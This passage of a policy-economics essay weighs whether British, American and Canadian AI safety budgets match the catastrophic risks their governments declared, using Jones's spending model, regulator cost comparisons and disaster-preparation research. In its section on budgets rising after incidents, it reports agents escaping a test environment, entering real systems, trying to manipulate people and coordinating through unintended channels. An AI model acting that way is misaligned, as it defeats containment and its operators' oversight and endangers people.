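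The threshold depends heavily on both the assumed probability and the assumed scale of the disaster. If the risk is 1 percent, the same $100 million has to remove only 0.0003 percent of it. If the risk is one in a million, it has to remove about 3 percent. For a smaller disaster, such as a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that kills 100,000 Americans, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the program has to remove a tenth of the risk. The Bletchley Declaration's term "catastrophic" could describe either disaster.

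This calculation tests whether a given budget is worthwhile, but it can't identify the best budget. The first $100 million might do a great deal of good and the next $100 million almost none. Finding the best budget also requires an assumption about how quickly the risk falls as spending rises.

### Jones's model

The best-known attempt is by Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person with income *y* who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses *x* to maximize

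*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, *V* is the value of the life that follows, and *β* discounts that value because it comes later. More spending lowers consumption today but raises the chance of survival.

In the baseline case, the period lasts ten years and the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk would remain no matter how much was spent, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the rest. Jones varied these assumptions one at a time.

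| Case | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The justified spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In a third of them, no spending was justified because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones for Stanford's business school.

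Apart from the 29.5 percent, these results count only people alive today, so they are a fair match for the governments' joint texts, which almost never mention future generations. For the 29.5 percent, Jones added one future generation as large as today's population and valued each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a middle-aged American. Shulman and Thornley find that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. Large spending on prevention therefore doesn't require unusual views about people who might never be born.

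### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports the model with an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be justified if AI is at least as dangerous.

Jones accepts that the parallel with Covid is limited, and other economists have pressed the point. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that Covid's deaths and the cost of preventing them were both clear, whereas AI risk is more speculative and it is less obvious what the money would buy. People who stayed at home during the pandemic also protected themselves first. But a country that pays for AI safety research shares the benefit with the whole world, so Judith Chevalier (2025) argues in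 *Existential AI risk* that its own citizens have less reason to pay.

The pandemic is evidence that people will pay a lot to avoid a danger they can see. It is weak evidence of how much they would pay to avoid a danger that most of them have never experienced, and it can't be used to judge whether 4 percent was the right amount.

### An apparent error in the totals

The baseline result of 15.8 percent is inconsistent with another of Jones's figures. The March 2025 draft values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP, more than twice what it could save. The draft seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

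In the baseline case in Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a whole year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. If costs are counted in full, the best amount to spend in this case is therefore zero.

The simulations use the same equations, so their results are probably much too high as well. The abstract of the published chapter still recommends spending at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios, and Jones calls $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify" in the slides, but neither figure is a safe target for a government.

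A simpler rule in the same paper still works if applied to total spending. Raising a budget by 1 percent is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The best total budget therefore equals the expected loss multiplied by the *elasticity*, the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in spending. Jones thought an elasticity of at least 0.01 was plausible. At 0.01, each doubling of the budget removes about 0.7 percent of the risk.

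The next table applies this rule to the United States, assuming 340 million people, $10 million per life and spending spread over ten years. The last three columns give the best yearly budget.

| Risk of everyone's death within ten years | Expected loss | If each doubling removes 0.7% of the risk | If it removes 0.07% | If it removes 0.007% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $34tn | $34bn | $3.4bn | $340m |
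| 0.1% | $3.4tn | $3.4bn | $340m | $34m |
| 0.01% | $340bn | $340m | $34m | $3.4m |
| One in a million | $3.4bn | $3.4m | $0.34m | $0.03m |

The US center's $10 million is about right for a 0.1 percent risk if each doubling of its budget removes only 0.002 percent of the danger. A higher risk or more effective spending would justify a larger budget. But $10 million is too much in some cells of the table, so the size of the possible disaster doesn't determine the right budget by itself.

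### What would the money achieve?

The elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, because nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the chance of a catastrophe. An institute can count the models it has tested and the vulnerabilities it has found, but it can't count any disasters it has prevented.

Joshua Gans makes a more radical objection in *i think we will be ok*. He thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, which won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, a bigger testing budget would achieve little, and the real cost of safety would be lost economic growth. But his objection concerns AI systems that turn on humanity. He also thinks people need to pay more attention to malicious humans using AI, a danger that tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons address directly.

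Poor organization can also waste additional money. Paris Peace Forum (2026), a white paper from a nonprofit that works on international cooperation, estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in advancing AI, but it still considers the way money is allocated the main constraint. Evaluation teams each use their own benchmarks, model access and computing power, so nobody can easily compare or build on their findings. A government that doubled its institute's budget without fixing this might get much less than twice the benefit.

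Shulman and Thornley give one of the few estimates of how much spending could reduce the risk. They consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. Even if each life is valued at only $7 million and future benefits are discounted at a steep 7 percent a year, a 0.1-point reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans.

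Most of the package is for biological defenses. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of it, or $1 billion a year, which is 100 times the US center's budget. At the same cautious values, the $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of the AI measures separately, and their 0.1 points is a judgment rather than a measurement. Still, one in 65,000 is a small reduction to require of a program that would cover research on how AI systems work and how to control them, as well as the design of rules for developers.

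Uncertainty about results is a better reason to raise a budget in steps than to keep it small. NIST left about a quarter of its AI money unused in 2025, so it could hardly have spent $1 billion well the next year. A center that started with $10 million and doubled its budget every year would pass $1 billion in its eighth year. Congress could check after each increase whether the extra staff had found anything useful.

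### The missing probability

The declarations give no probability of catastrophe, so estimates usually come from surveys of experts. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari doubts that such answers are reliable, because people judge small probabilities badly and are influenced by how questions are worded. Critics have also accused the survey's organizers of assuming from the start that AI is an existential danger. These are good reasons to discount the figure, but dividing even the lower estimate by 50 gives 0.1 percent, the risk used in the worked example.

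Working backwards from the budget also gives the level of risk that would justify it. If the US center removes 1 percent of the risk, its $10 million a year pays for itself when the risk over the decade is at least one in 340,000. If it removes 0.01 percent, the risk must be at least about one in 3,400. Since officials who think the risk is higher than that can't defend the center's size by calling the risk too small, they would have to argue that a larger center would achieve little more.

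Another possibility, raised by Lashkari, is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. This approach treats ignorance as a reason for caution. It favors higher spending as long as the spending works, but someone still has to decide which probabilities are plausible.

Governments could set a maximum tolerable risk and spend money or slow AI down until the danger is below it, but choosing that maximum is no easier than pricing the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how much risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept in exchange for economic growth of 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a fairly strong aversion to risk, its table gives a limit of about 0.28 percent (the text beside it has 0.0028 percent, apparently by mistake). With a somewhat weaker aversion to risk, the limit is 45 percent,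 so the answer depends heavily on small differences in how people are assumed to value extra wealth.

### A third of the AI budget

Setting safety spending as a fixed share of research budgets avoids these calculations. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper came out a week before the Bletchley summit (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023), and *Science* published it in May 2024. At the time, an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

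A third of the total is half as much as everything else receives, which is a safety share of 50 percent as defined here. The middle estimates for actual shares were 12 percent in Britain, 2.1 percent in Canada and 0.3 percent in the United States. The next table shows what the institutes would receive if governments kept their main AI budgets the same size but gave the institutes a third. The British figures include the October 2026 package, spread over four years.

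| Country | Main AI budget per year | One third | Institute's budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £866m ($1,160m) | £289m ($387m) | £90m ($121m) |
| United States, excluding defense | $3,300m | $1,100m | $10m |
| Canada | C$480m ($346m) | C$160m ($115m) | C$10m ($7m) |

To meet the call by Bengio and colleagues, Britain would have to multiply its institute's budget by 3, Canada by 16, and the United States by 110. The true gaps are smaller, because the call covers much more than testing by a government institute. It also includes research on bias, on how AI systems reach their decisions, and on defenses against AI-assisted attacks. Safety research at universities would therefore count, as would some of Britain's new biosecurity and cyber programs.

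The proposal's main weakness is that the one-third share isn't based on any estimate of the danger. Bengio and colleagues justify it in general terms by "the stakes" and don't explain why a third is better than a fifth or a half. The proposal also ties safety spending to a government's AI research budget, which doesn't track the risk. A government that doubled that budget to fund AI for railways and hospitals would owe twice as much for safety, even if frontier models were no more dangerous. A country with no AI research budget would owe nothing, although its people would be just as exposed. A government could also reach the target by cutting its other AI research instead of spending more on safety.

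The rule is still practical, because ministers can apply it without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe and outsiders can check it from published accounts. It also forces a government that is speeding up AI development to spend more on controlling it. The link between building AI and the danger it creates is much closer for companies, which do most of the frontier research.

Companies have made similar promises about computing power. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) models an imaginary company that initially gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety, 50 percent to making models more capable and 45 percent to customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on,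 would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the company starts from a safer position. These large effects depend on Gan's assumptions about risk and research returns, so they can't show that real safety research would work as well.

Gan also notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that good safety research can make models more capable. Any rule based on a share of spending would give organizations a reason to relabel their existing work. A program can also keep its label after its work changes, as Britain's Safeguarded AI program did when it moved toward adoption on the same budget.

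### What nuclear, aviation and medicines regulators cost

For decades, governments have paid to oversee dangerous technologies. Bengio and colleagues name nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals among the areas where oversight has worked, and say AI institutions need far more money and talent than almost any current plan would give them. The figures below are rounded and date from around 2024, so they are useful only for comparing scale.

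| Regulator | Approximate yearly cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | just under $1bn | mostly fees from license holders |
| Safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration | $1.7bn | mostly taxes on air tickets and fuel |
| Human drugs program of the US Food and Drug Administration | over $2bn | about two-thirds from industry fees |
| Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation | £100m ($134m) | almost entirely industry fees |

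Each of the three American programs costs roughly 100 to 200 times as much as the US center. Britain's AI institute, by contrast, would cost nearly as much as the country's nuclear regulator if the institute's new money were spread over four years.

Nuclear regulators charge fees to the companies they oversee, which greatly reduces what taxpayers spend. After fees, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs taxpayers something like $140 million a year, and Britain's nuclear regulator costs them very little. British taxpayers therefore spend much more on the country's AI institute than on regulating nuclear safety. AI developers could pay for their own oversight in the same way, but a government would need a law to make them, since neither the UK institute nor the US center has that power. A fee set by law would also be more secure than free computing credits, because a company couldn't withdraw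 it after a bad test result.

Mature regulators also license products, inspect thousands of sites or aircraft, and can shut down an operator, while the AI safety institutes mostly test and advise. The regulators have settled methods and oversee large industries, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models. A $1 billion budget for the US center would therefore be hard to justify by this comparison alone.

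Dividing each agency's budget by the number of reactors or companies to oversee gives a fairer comparison. The United States has 94 commercial power reactors, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs about $10 million per reactor, although it also oversees medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. The US center has less than $2 million for each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord. At $10 million each, overseeing ten developers would cost $100 million a year, which happens to be the amount in the amendment that Obernolte withdrew in June 2026. Inspecting a developer is very different from inspecting a reactor, so this match is weak support for either figure.

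Settled methods can also make oversight cheaper. An inspector examining a familiar reactor design follows procedures developed over decades. AI testers have to invent their procedures while the models change every few months, and their tests can miss dangerous abilities. A young field may therefore need more money per product than an old one, at least until its methods are reliable. Bengio and colleagues propose shifting part of that cost to developers by requiring them to make a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Governments would still have to employ people qualified to evaluate safety cases.

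### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

Asteroid defense is a closer match in one respect, because it also protects people against a disaster that nobody alive has experienced. Chevalier puts the chance of a collision that would destroy all or much of the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year. The government spent roughly $300 million on asteroid defense in 2025, 30 times what the US center may spend. The worked example's risk of 0.1 percent over ten years is about 40 times as large per year as the asteroid risk.

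Chevalier doesn't think the asteroid budget is generous. She guesses that American efforts have halved the risk for a total of about $3 billion, which implies the government paid only about $750,000 per statistical life, about a tenth of the value Jones used. Using her figure in the worked example would lower the expected loss from $3.4 trillion to $255 billion, and the center's $10 million a year would have to remove about 0.04 percent of the risk to pay for itself. With Jones's elasticity of 0.01, the best budget would still be around $255 million a year.

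Unlike AI safety researchers, engineers working on asteroid defense know what they have to do and can check whether it works. In 2022, NASA changed an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. No institute can yet run a comparable test of whether people would keep control of a much more capable AI system.

Countries also have an incentive to let others pay for protection against asteroids and AI. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley calculate that a measure costing $1 trillion could be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. The international network of AI institutes seems to have no budget of its own, and its members would need a way to divide such costs before they could fund measures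 together.

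## Do small budgets show that governments do not mean what they sign?

A small budget is weak evidence that a government disbelieves its own warnings, because governments also spend little on preventing disasters whose risk nobody doubts. The American budget is harder to excuse than the British one. But President Trump's administration did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, so anyone who accuses it of insincerity has to rely on the weaker texts it did sign.

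### The argument from spending to belief

The accusation has four steps:

1. Governments have signed statements that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm.
2. A government that believed this would spend in proportion to the danger.
3. Governments spend far less than that.
4. Therefore they do not believe what they signed.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Governments did sign the statements, and most of the proposed standards would require larger budgets, especially in the United States. The doubtful premise is that governments that believe a risk is serious will spend in proportion to it.

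The Bletchley Declaration gives no probability of catastrophe, so a minister who thinks one very unlikely can sign it honestly and still spend almost nothing. People also fail to act on dangers they believe are real. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites figures from the 1990s showing that only 20 to 27 percent of households in America's high-risk flood areas had flood insurance. Some of the uninsured may have underestimated the risk or lacked the money, but few can have thought floods were impossible.

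The people who sign a declaration also may not control the budget. In Britain, the Treasury controls the money, whichever department negotiates the declaration. In the United States, the administration signs, but Congress appropriates the money. A small budget may mean that the people who control the money never shared the signers' worry, in which case neither group was necessarily dishonest.

A small budget is strong evidence of insincerity only if sincere governments rarely underspend. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 percent chance that a government is sincere, and 95 percent of insincere governments would spend too little. If only 10 percent of sincere governments would also spend too little, a small budget lowers the chance of sincerity to about 10 percent. If 80 percent of them would, the chance falls only to about 46 percent. Research on natural disasters suggests that sincere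 governments often underspend.

### Spending on disasters that nobody doubts

Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. They looked at how each county's vote changed when its funding changed, so that lasting differences between counties would not affect the comparison. Raising relief spending after a disaster from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in that county. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

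Yet each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an extra dollar would probably prevent less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $195 million a year on preparation and $3 billion on relief, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. It spent this little on preparation even though it did not doubt that hurricanes would happen.

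Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost crops, won votes. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect. The work of AI safety institutes resembles community relief because it protects everyone a little but pays no one directly. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the attacks of September 2001 as a case where governments did invest heavily in prevention, perhaps too heavily. Unlike model evaluations, which few voters will ever see, airport security is visible to travelers every time they fly.

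In *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. More patient people gave more to preparation, but people who had lived through disasters did not. In further experiments, support for protection rose when people read that it worked well or cost little. No institute can give voters a figure for how well AI testing works, because nobody has measured how much it lowers the risk.

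Some evidence suggests that politicians are more at fault than voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that the public supports preparation more than legislators typically assume. A politician who underestimates this support will underspend even if voters would have rewarded a larger budget.

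All of this research is American and concerns events such as storms and floods. An AI catastrophe could be far worse, so the same neglect would be harder to forgive. But the research shows that a government can be certain of a danger, have a cheap way to reduce it, and still spend too little.

### Staff, model access and legal power

A lack of money may not be holding the institutes back. If it isn't, we would expect unspent budgets, empty posts and refusals of access that more money could not have prevented, and there is some evidence of each. NIST left about a quarter of its AI money unspent in 2025 and had fewer staff than positions. The UK institute has the largest known budget of any testing institute, but it lost early access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026. Access was already a problem under the Conservative government. Computer Weekly reported that MPs were worried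 about developers who had not let the institute test some models before release, despite what they had agreed at Bletchley.

Staff shortages are partly a budget problem, however, because the institutes pay less than the companies that compete for the same people. Legal power depends much less on budgets, since passing a law costs a government very little. Britain's Labour government once promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers have since rejected the idea, and Britain still has no such law.

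A sincere government could have reasons for holding back, such as the risk of losing the companies' goodwill. But it could have foreseen that risk when it made its promise. Problems with staffing and access are good excuses for a modest budget but much weaker ones for leaving the law unchanged.

### Laws that make companies pay

A government can also reduce a danger without spending much itself by requiring companies to do the work. If this explained the small budgets, public spending would be lowest where companies' legal duties are strictest.

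The idea that governments spend less on safety testing when the law makes developers pay for it fits the European Union fairly well. The EU's AI Act makes developers pay for safety tests, and the European Commission's main contract for outside testing is small. Britain also fits, because it has no such law and a comparatively large institute.

This does not describe the United States, which has neither a federal law of this kind nor much public spending, or Australia, whose institute is small and has no regulatory powers. The White House Accord does pass the cost of safety checks to companies, but it is voluntary. It can replace public testing only if the companies keep to it, and checking whether they do also costs money.

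Americans may still benefit from the European law. A developer that sells the same model in the United States and Europe has to test it for European regulators, and the tests make it safer for everyone.

### Leaving safety to other countries

Protection from an AI catastrophe is a *global public good*, a benefit that every country enjoys whether or not it paid. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the risks were "inherently transnational" and that no country could deal with them alone.

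Suppose a safety program costs $1 billion and prevents $30 billion of losses, spread evenly across the world's population. The United States has about 4 percent of that population, so it would gain $1.2 billion and could barely justify paying for the program alone. Britain has less than 1 percent and would gain about $250 million, far less than the program costs. The world would get back 30 times the cost, yet most countries would do best by waiting for another country to pay, however firmly they believed in the danger.

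If governments reasoned like this, large countries would spend more relative to their income than small ones, because they keep more of the benefit. Many smaller countries do spend little, and 18 of the 28 that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration appear to have no institute. But Britain, the smaller economy, was spending about 60 times as much on its institute as the United States relative to national income, even before the October increase. Britain is also offering its institute's expertise to other countries rather than leaving the work to them. It may get private benefits in return, such as influence over international standards and an early look at new models.

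A government free rides when it leaves others to pay for reducing a danger it believes in, so evidence of free riding is evidence that the government is sincere. But governments that worried about both the danger and each other's contributions would also look for a way to share the cost, and the institutes' international network has hardly begun to do that.

### Competition with rivals

Officials who believe they are in a race may accept that AI is dangerous and still put capability first. Trump's statements support this explanation. According to Quinn, he called the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, a "wake up call" and told American companies to concentrate on winning. The American safety share is also far below the British one. British politicians have felt the same pressure. Tech Monitor reported that a House of Lords committee warned, while the Conservatives were in office, that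 a narrow focus on safety could leave the country behind in AI.

Competition is a poor explanation for small safety budgets, though it explains large capability budgets well. Raising the US center's budget from $10 million to $27 million would not let a rival overtake the United States. The extra $17 million is about a third of 1 percent of the $5 billion that federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

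It better explains the lack of binding rules, since a compulsory test could delay an important release by weeks. Even so, the White House put American agencies' reviews ahead of the UK institute's in September 2026, which suggests it takes testing seriously, at least for national security. That decision also means that the center's budget may understate American spending on tests, because other agencies could be paying for some of the work.

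### Changes of government

Perhaps the leaders who signed were sincere and their successors cared less. If so, we would expect spending to fall after a change of government, and the new leaders to talk less about the danger.

The US government's language did change. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration took "safety" out of the center's name. But Trump also asked Congress for nearly three times the center's 2026 budget. Whether the center's budget fell after Biden left office is unknown.

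The change of administration matters even more for the charge of insincerity. Biden's administration signed the Bletchley Declaration. Trump's has endorsed only vaguer texts, so it can't be insincere about what the declaration says, though it may be badly wrong about the danger.

In Britain the concern outlasted a change of party and a later change of prime minister. Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute. Labour kept it, and in the transcript Byrne published, Burnham credits Sunak with creating a "global asset". Labour planned the flat funding in 2025 and also announced the increase in 2026, so the budget did not follow party lines either.

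Democrats take over the majority in the US Congress in January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). If the center's funding then rises sharply, that will suggest party control affects its budget more than it now appears to.

### Budgets that rise after incidents

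Governments set budgets a year or more ahead, so slow spending doesn't prove indifference. If this delay explains the small budgets, spending should rise in the first budgets written after a shock.

In Narayan's account, AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment in the summer of 2026, got into real systems and tried to persuade people to take actions that the agents' operators had not intended. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels that nobody had meant them to have. OpenAI and Anthropic reported such incidents, and the UK institute reported some from its own tests.

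| Period in 2026 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July incident at Hugging Face | Plan for £60m a year until 2030 | $10m appropriation, $27m request, House bill for $20m a year |
| September | Minister cites £115m for biosecurity and for responding to incidents with AI agents | Voluntary accord with six companies |
| October | £120m more for the institute | Stopgap law at about the 2026 rate |
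| November | Prime minister calls for a G20 agreement | Senate committee releases a draft spending bill |

Britain found new money for its institute about three months after the Hugging Face incident. Parliament pressed the government in the meantime. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to ask the government what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 13 October, another committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Eleven days later, the Treasury announced the £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News also linked the package to pressure from the incidents.

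The order of events fits the idea that budgets rise after incidents, but it doesn't prove the incidents caused the increase. Burnham had been in office for only about four months by early December, so his arrival and the incidents came close together. A new prime minister preparing his first Budget might have raised the institute's funding anyway. The £115 million is also hard to interpret because the October package funds almost the same purposes and may include some of the same money.

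In the United States, every known proposal to enlarge the center predates the Hugging Face incident. The White House responded to the incidents with the accord, and the center's funding did not change. It is too early to call this a refusal, because Congress has not finished its first full-year spending bill since the summer. But Congress can make exceptions for urgent needs in a stopgap law, and the center is still operating at roughly its old funding rate. If the final bill also leaves it with about $10 million, and the president requests no more than that for 2028, delay will no longer plausibly explain the lack of an increase.

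Increases that follow a disaster can also fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities, according to surveys cited by Healy and Malhotra. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed slightly, which may account for part of the fall. Hurricane Betsy in 1965 had led to a federal project to protect the city, which was due for completion in 1978 but was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

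Waiting for incidents before acting works tolerably well for floods, which recur and which cities survive, but it could fail completely for AI if the first serious disaster were irreversible. The incidents of 2026 gave people a chance to learn without such a disaster, but they are not clearly a reason for larger institutes. Narayan said that existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, which suggests that some of the most urgent work is for the organizations that run the agents.

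### What critics and defenders can say

The critics' case is strongest when they point to steps that cost almost nothing and that governments have not taken. Scarce specialists and slow budgets can't explain why Britain has not passed the law it promised, or why the US center stopped publishing its reports. In September 2026 Narayan promised to invest "in parallel" in using AI and in controlling it, but even with the October money, Britain's main programs for building and adopting AI will get more than eight times as much as the institute over four years.

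Critics can add that several of the usual excuses do not apply to the United States. Most of the leading Western developers are American companies, so Congress could require them to provide access. The country is rich enough to benefit from its own spending even if no other country contributes. The requested increase is also so small that neither competition nor a shortage of money can explain its absence.

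Defenders can reply that governments believed what they signed and nothing stronger. According to SCL, the House of Lords committee that worried about falling behind also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated. It considered catastrophes less likely than more limited harms such as cyberattacks, but it could not rule catastrophes out, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. A government with the same view could sign the Bletchley Declaration in good faith and spend tens of millions of pounds a year on an institute.

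British ministers have also said things that are unlikely to win them votes. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. That is good evidence of concern about attacks on banks, but not about losing control of AI.

For Britain, the defenders have the better argument up to the autumn of 2026. The government built an expert institute from almost nothing and gave it more money soon after the danger became easier to see. Burnham's statement of 30 November makes the same defense harder to use in future, because he called the present a "dangerous tipping point" and can't later explain a flat budget by saying he thought the danger was remote. He has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The next spending review will therefore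 be a better test of sincerity than the last one, which came before the incidents and the warning.

The critics are right that the US budget is hard to defend, but they have not shown that anyone lied. The present administration has said comparatively little about catastrophic AI risk, and its low spending on the center is consistent with that.

### Does the gap show indifference to posterity?

The declarations are mainly about harm to people who are alive now or soon will be, so a government with a small safety budget is not breaking a promise to later generations. Its budget is also very weak evidence of how much it cares about those generations.

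Suppose that protecting living Americans justified spending $340 million a year, and that counting future generations would raise the figure to $680 million. A government that spent only $340 million would apparently be giving future people no weight. But $10 million is far below what the interests of living citizens alone would justify. A government that thought the risk tiny might spend that amount whether it cared deeply about future generations or not at all.

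Healy and Malhotra estimate that about half of the benefit of preparing for natural disasters came within a single election cycle, yet voters still didn't reward it. So people neglect prevention even when they would soon benefit from it themselves. Bechtel and Mannino found that patient people favor preparation, but this doesn't show that they care about future generations, because someone can be patient about their own future and indifferent to people born a century later.

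Better evidence would come from programs whose benefits arrive mostly after today's voters are dead, such as the permanent storage of nuclear waste. Comparing money for stopping ordinary cyberattacks with money for preventing extinction within AI budgets would provide weaker evidence. Britain's October package favors cyber defense and biosecurity over the institute, but extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so a government that neglects it may think it very unlikely.
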